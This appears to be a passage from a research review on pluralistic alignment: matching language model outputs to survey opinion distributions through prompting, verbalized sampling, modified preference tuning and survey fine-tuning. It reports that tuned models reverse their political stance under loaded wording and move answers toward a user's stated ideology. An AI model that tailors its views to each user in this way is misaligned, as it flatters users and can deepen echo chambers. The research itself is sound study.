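Suh and colleagues repeated the test on newer base models and reported each prompt separately. They used about 500 OpinionQA questions and 22 groups, and measured the average Wasserstein distance between the predicted answers and each group's actual answers. An even split across the options scored 0.178. A random resample of the respondents scored 0.031, which is roughly the best any method could achieve. Llama 3 70B scored 0.138 when the prompt gave the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, only about a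 quarter of the way from the even split to the resample. When the prompt told it to answer as a member of the group, it scored 0.209, worse than an even split.

These prompts aim at steerable pluralism, and at distributional pluralism within each group. They can also make a model's politics depend too much on the user. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten tuned models on ten contentious topics in the US, the UK and Australia. They changed politically loaded terms but kept the underlying question the same, for instance replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". This reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Telling the models that the user was liberal or conservative also moved their answers towards the user's side.

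Steerable pluralism means adopting a view on request, but these users had not requested one. This kind of adaptation can make a model look diverse when researchers pool its answers across users, even though each user mostly sees their own side. Santurkar and colleagues had warned that steerability could deepen polarisation and create echo chambers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not test whether the adapted answers affect users' opinions.

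### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Raising the temperature may not add enough variety. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's two most likely answers could differ by 14 units of log probability even when the prompt asked for a 70/30 split. Producing that split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2.

GPT-4o reproduces a distribution much more accurately when it writes out the whole distribution in a single response than when it gives one random answer at a time. Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that asked for one answer at a time, including prompts with examples, step-by-step reasoning and warnings about bias, and the average error ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. Two prompts that asked for the whole distribution had an error of 0.03. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this difference the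 knowledge-to-simulation gap.

The error is larger on real survey questions, where the model has to estimate the distribution as well as report it. GPT-4o's direct estimates were still less than half as far from Pew's results as its pooled persona answers. On the 25 questions where the direct estimates were worst, their error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the persona answers.

Some simulations need a separate answer from each persona. For these, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the distance to Pew's results from 0.46 to 0.36 with the same number of calls. Almost any added noise would bring such uniform answers closer to a divided public, so they also checked whether simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the same direction as real ones. They did on 76% of questions, up from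 64%. Varying only spaces, punctuation and opening words had no such benefit.

Zhang and colleagues developed a more general prompt, verbalized sampling, which asks for about five responses with a probability for each. In creative writing, it made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. More capable models benefited more. The researchers argue that tuning pushes a model toward its most likely answer to any prompt, but that when the prompt asks for a distribution, the most likely answer is itself a varied list.

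Recovering the base model's diversity need not bring a model's answers closer to public opinion, because the spread of those answers depends on what the model learned in pretraining. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each, the probabilities closely followed how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Web text may overrepresent some political views just as it overrepresents some states.

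Asking for probabilities may also add little if the user only wants more answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling, which asks for probabilities, with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers and the instructions were in the user's message, the plain request covered 93% of the possible answers and verbalized sampling covered 87%. When the instructions were in the system prompt, the plain request covered 76% and verbalized sampling covered 78%.

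Prompting a model to list five views with probabilities can improve different kinds of pluralism, depending on how the list is used. A user who reads all five gets something close to Overton pluralism, provided the list covers the reasonable views. A program that samples one view using the stated probabilities can produce distributional pluralism, but only if those probabilities match how common each view is in the population.

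### Preference tuning that leaves room for minorities

The KL penalty in RLHF encourages variety and closeness to the starting model at the same time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* separates them, in a method called Soft Preference Learning:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) + \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here α is the reward for entropy (unrelated to the α in typicality bias), and β is the weight on responses that the starting model found likely. Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. For two responses, the best policy is

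$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\; p(y)^{1/\alpha}$$

where p(y) is the share of raters who prefer y. At α = 1, the raters' shares enter the formula unchanged, and a small β leaves the starting model with little influence. If 80% of raters prefer answer A and β is 0.1, the formula gives:

| α | A after tuning, if 50% before | A after tuning, if 10% before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 99.9999% | 99.999% |
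| 0.2 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 91% |
| 1 | 80% | 76% |

Raising β to 1 in ordinary RLHF would also give 80% in the first case, but only 31% in the second, because the starting model would have too much influence. Separating the terms avoids this.

In tests with Mistral-7B-Instruct, Soft Preference Learning produced more varied text than DPO and kept its quality better than DPO did at a high temperature. One story from the DPO model at a temperature of 1.4 ended in fragments of code. Raising the ordinary sampling temperature flattens the distribution for each token, so a long text has many chances to go wrong. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the distribution over whole responses, which keeps better responses more likely than worse ones.

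The method worked best with α between β and 1, because quality declined when α was high. The example stories used an α of twice β, and the second row of the table shows how small a share of answers the minority view gets at that ratio when β is 0.1. So a setting that makes stories more varied may still give nearly everyone the majority's political answer.

Full proportionality also has drawbacks. The method is meant to produce distributional pluralism among the raters who supplied the preferences, and they may not resemble the public. Full proportionality would also reproduce the raters' mistakes along with their opinions, so the best α for a political question could be a bad choice for a factual one.

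Developers can also train for Overton pluralism directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using RLHF to teach a single small model to present several perspectives. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needs a main model, a set of models trained on different communities, and another model to summarise their views. Suh and colleagues tested a version of Modular Pluralism on survey distributions and found that it predicted the most common answer more often than prompting did. But its distance from the full distribution was 0.285, far worse than predicting an equal share for every answer, so including more communities does not ensure that their views appear in the right proportions.

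### Training on survey distributions

If the aim is to match a population, survey results can serve as training data. Suh and colleagues collected 3,229 questions from Pew surveys, leaving out the surveys used in OpinionQA, and paired them with the answers of 22 groups. They fine-tuned base models to match each group's distribution over the options by minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{group}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}})$$

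This has the same minimum as cross-entropy, so the model does best by reproducing the group's shares.

The table compares the fine-tuned model with the best prompt used without training. The distances use the same scale as before, where an even split scores 0.178 and the resampled respondents score 0.031.

| Model | Best prompt | After survey training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
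| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

Suh and colleagues report reductions of 32% to 46%, although these averages imply 32% to 40%. The gains were similar on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. They also extended to groups not in the training data. Santurkar and colleagues found that every model represented people aged 65 and over poorly. For this group, the distance for Llama 2 7B fell from 0.195 to 0.115.

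Training also made the models more steerable. Before training, describing a group with a different level of education did not shift Llama 2 7B's answers to match the pattern among real people. After training it did, even for education levels missing from the training data. The method therefore improves distributional pluralism within groups and steerable pluralism between them. But all the tests used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether a chatbot trained this way would express a wider range of opinions in conversation. More training data should help, but Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much to reach a distance of 0.07.

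Another approach is to teach models the general skill of sampling from a distribution. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to draw random numbers from 24 families of mathematical distributions. On families the models had not seen, the error typically fell by a factor of two to four. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, though some became worse at arithmetic. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to sample from the distributions they state, and stresses that more diversity is not enough unless the answers match a specific target. If a model also had good estimates of public opinion, this skill could make its individual answers vary in line with those estimates. Baldelli and colleagues did not test the skill on political questions.

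### One model for each person

In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of a model for each of 18 Swiss election candidates, six German parties and 21 American voters. In the full method, training began with supervised fine-tuning on arguments that ended in an answer. Each copy then trained with GRPO, writing a short rationale and a choice and receiving a reward if the choice matched that of the person or party.

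The researchers tested the copies on other policy questions. They scored them with macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each type of answer equal weight, where 100 is perfect. The results for Magistral 24B, the best of three models, were:

| Data | Random guessing | Known answers in the prompt | Supervised only | Supervised, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss candidates | 50.0 | 66.2 | 67.6 | 70.7 |
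| German parties | 33.3 | 26.2 | 51.9 | 53.2 |
| American voters | 33.3 | 19.2 | 39.2 | 45.4 |

Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training raised scores by one to six points. The gain for German parties was smaller than the variation between runs, but with Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning slightly lowered the score for American voters. The Swiss and American tests had only 12 questions per person.

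The reward encourages each copy to settle on one answer. This suits a model of one person but would be a serious fault in a model of the public, so the variety has to come from training many copies. The method is steerable pluralism through training instead of prompting, and it could become distributional pluralism if someone trained copies for a representative sample of people. Berdoz and colleagues say this would currently take too much computation.

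Neutral answers were also the hardest to predict for the American voters, and scores were generally lower for people on the right than for people on the left. To test whether the model's own bias explained this gap, the researchers reversed every answer in the Swiss data and trained new copies. Scores rose for right-wing candidates and fell for left-wing ones, but the reversed right-wing profiles still scored below the original left-wing ones, so bias probably explains only part of the gap.

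The copies also narrowed the political range. On a map of Swiss politics, copies of left-wing candidates were on average further right than the candidates themselves, and copies of right-wing candidates were further left. A simulated parliament made up of these copies would probably be less divided than the real one.
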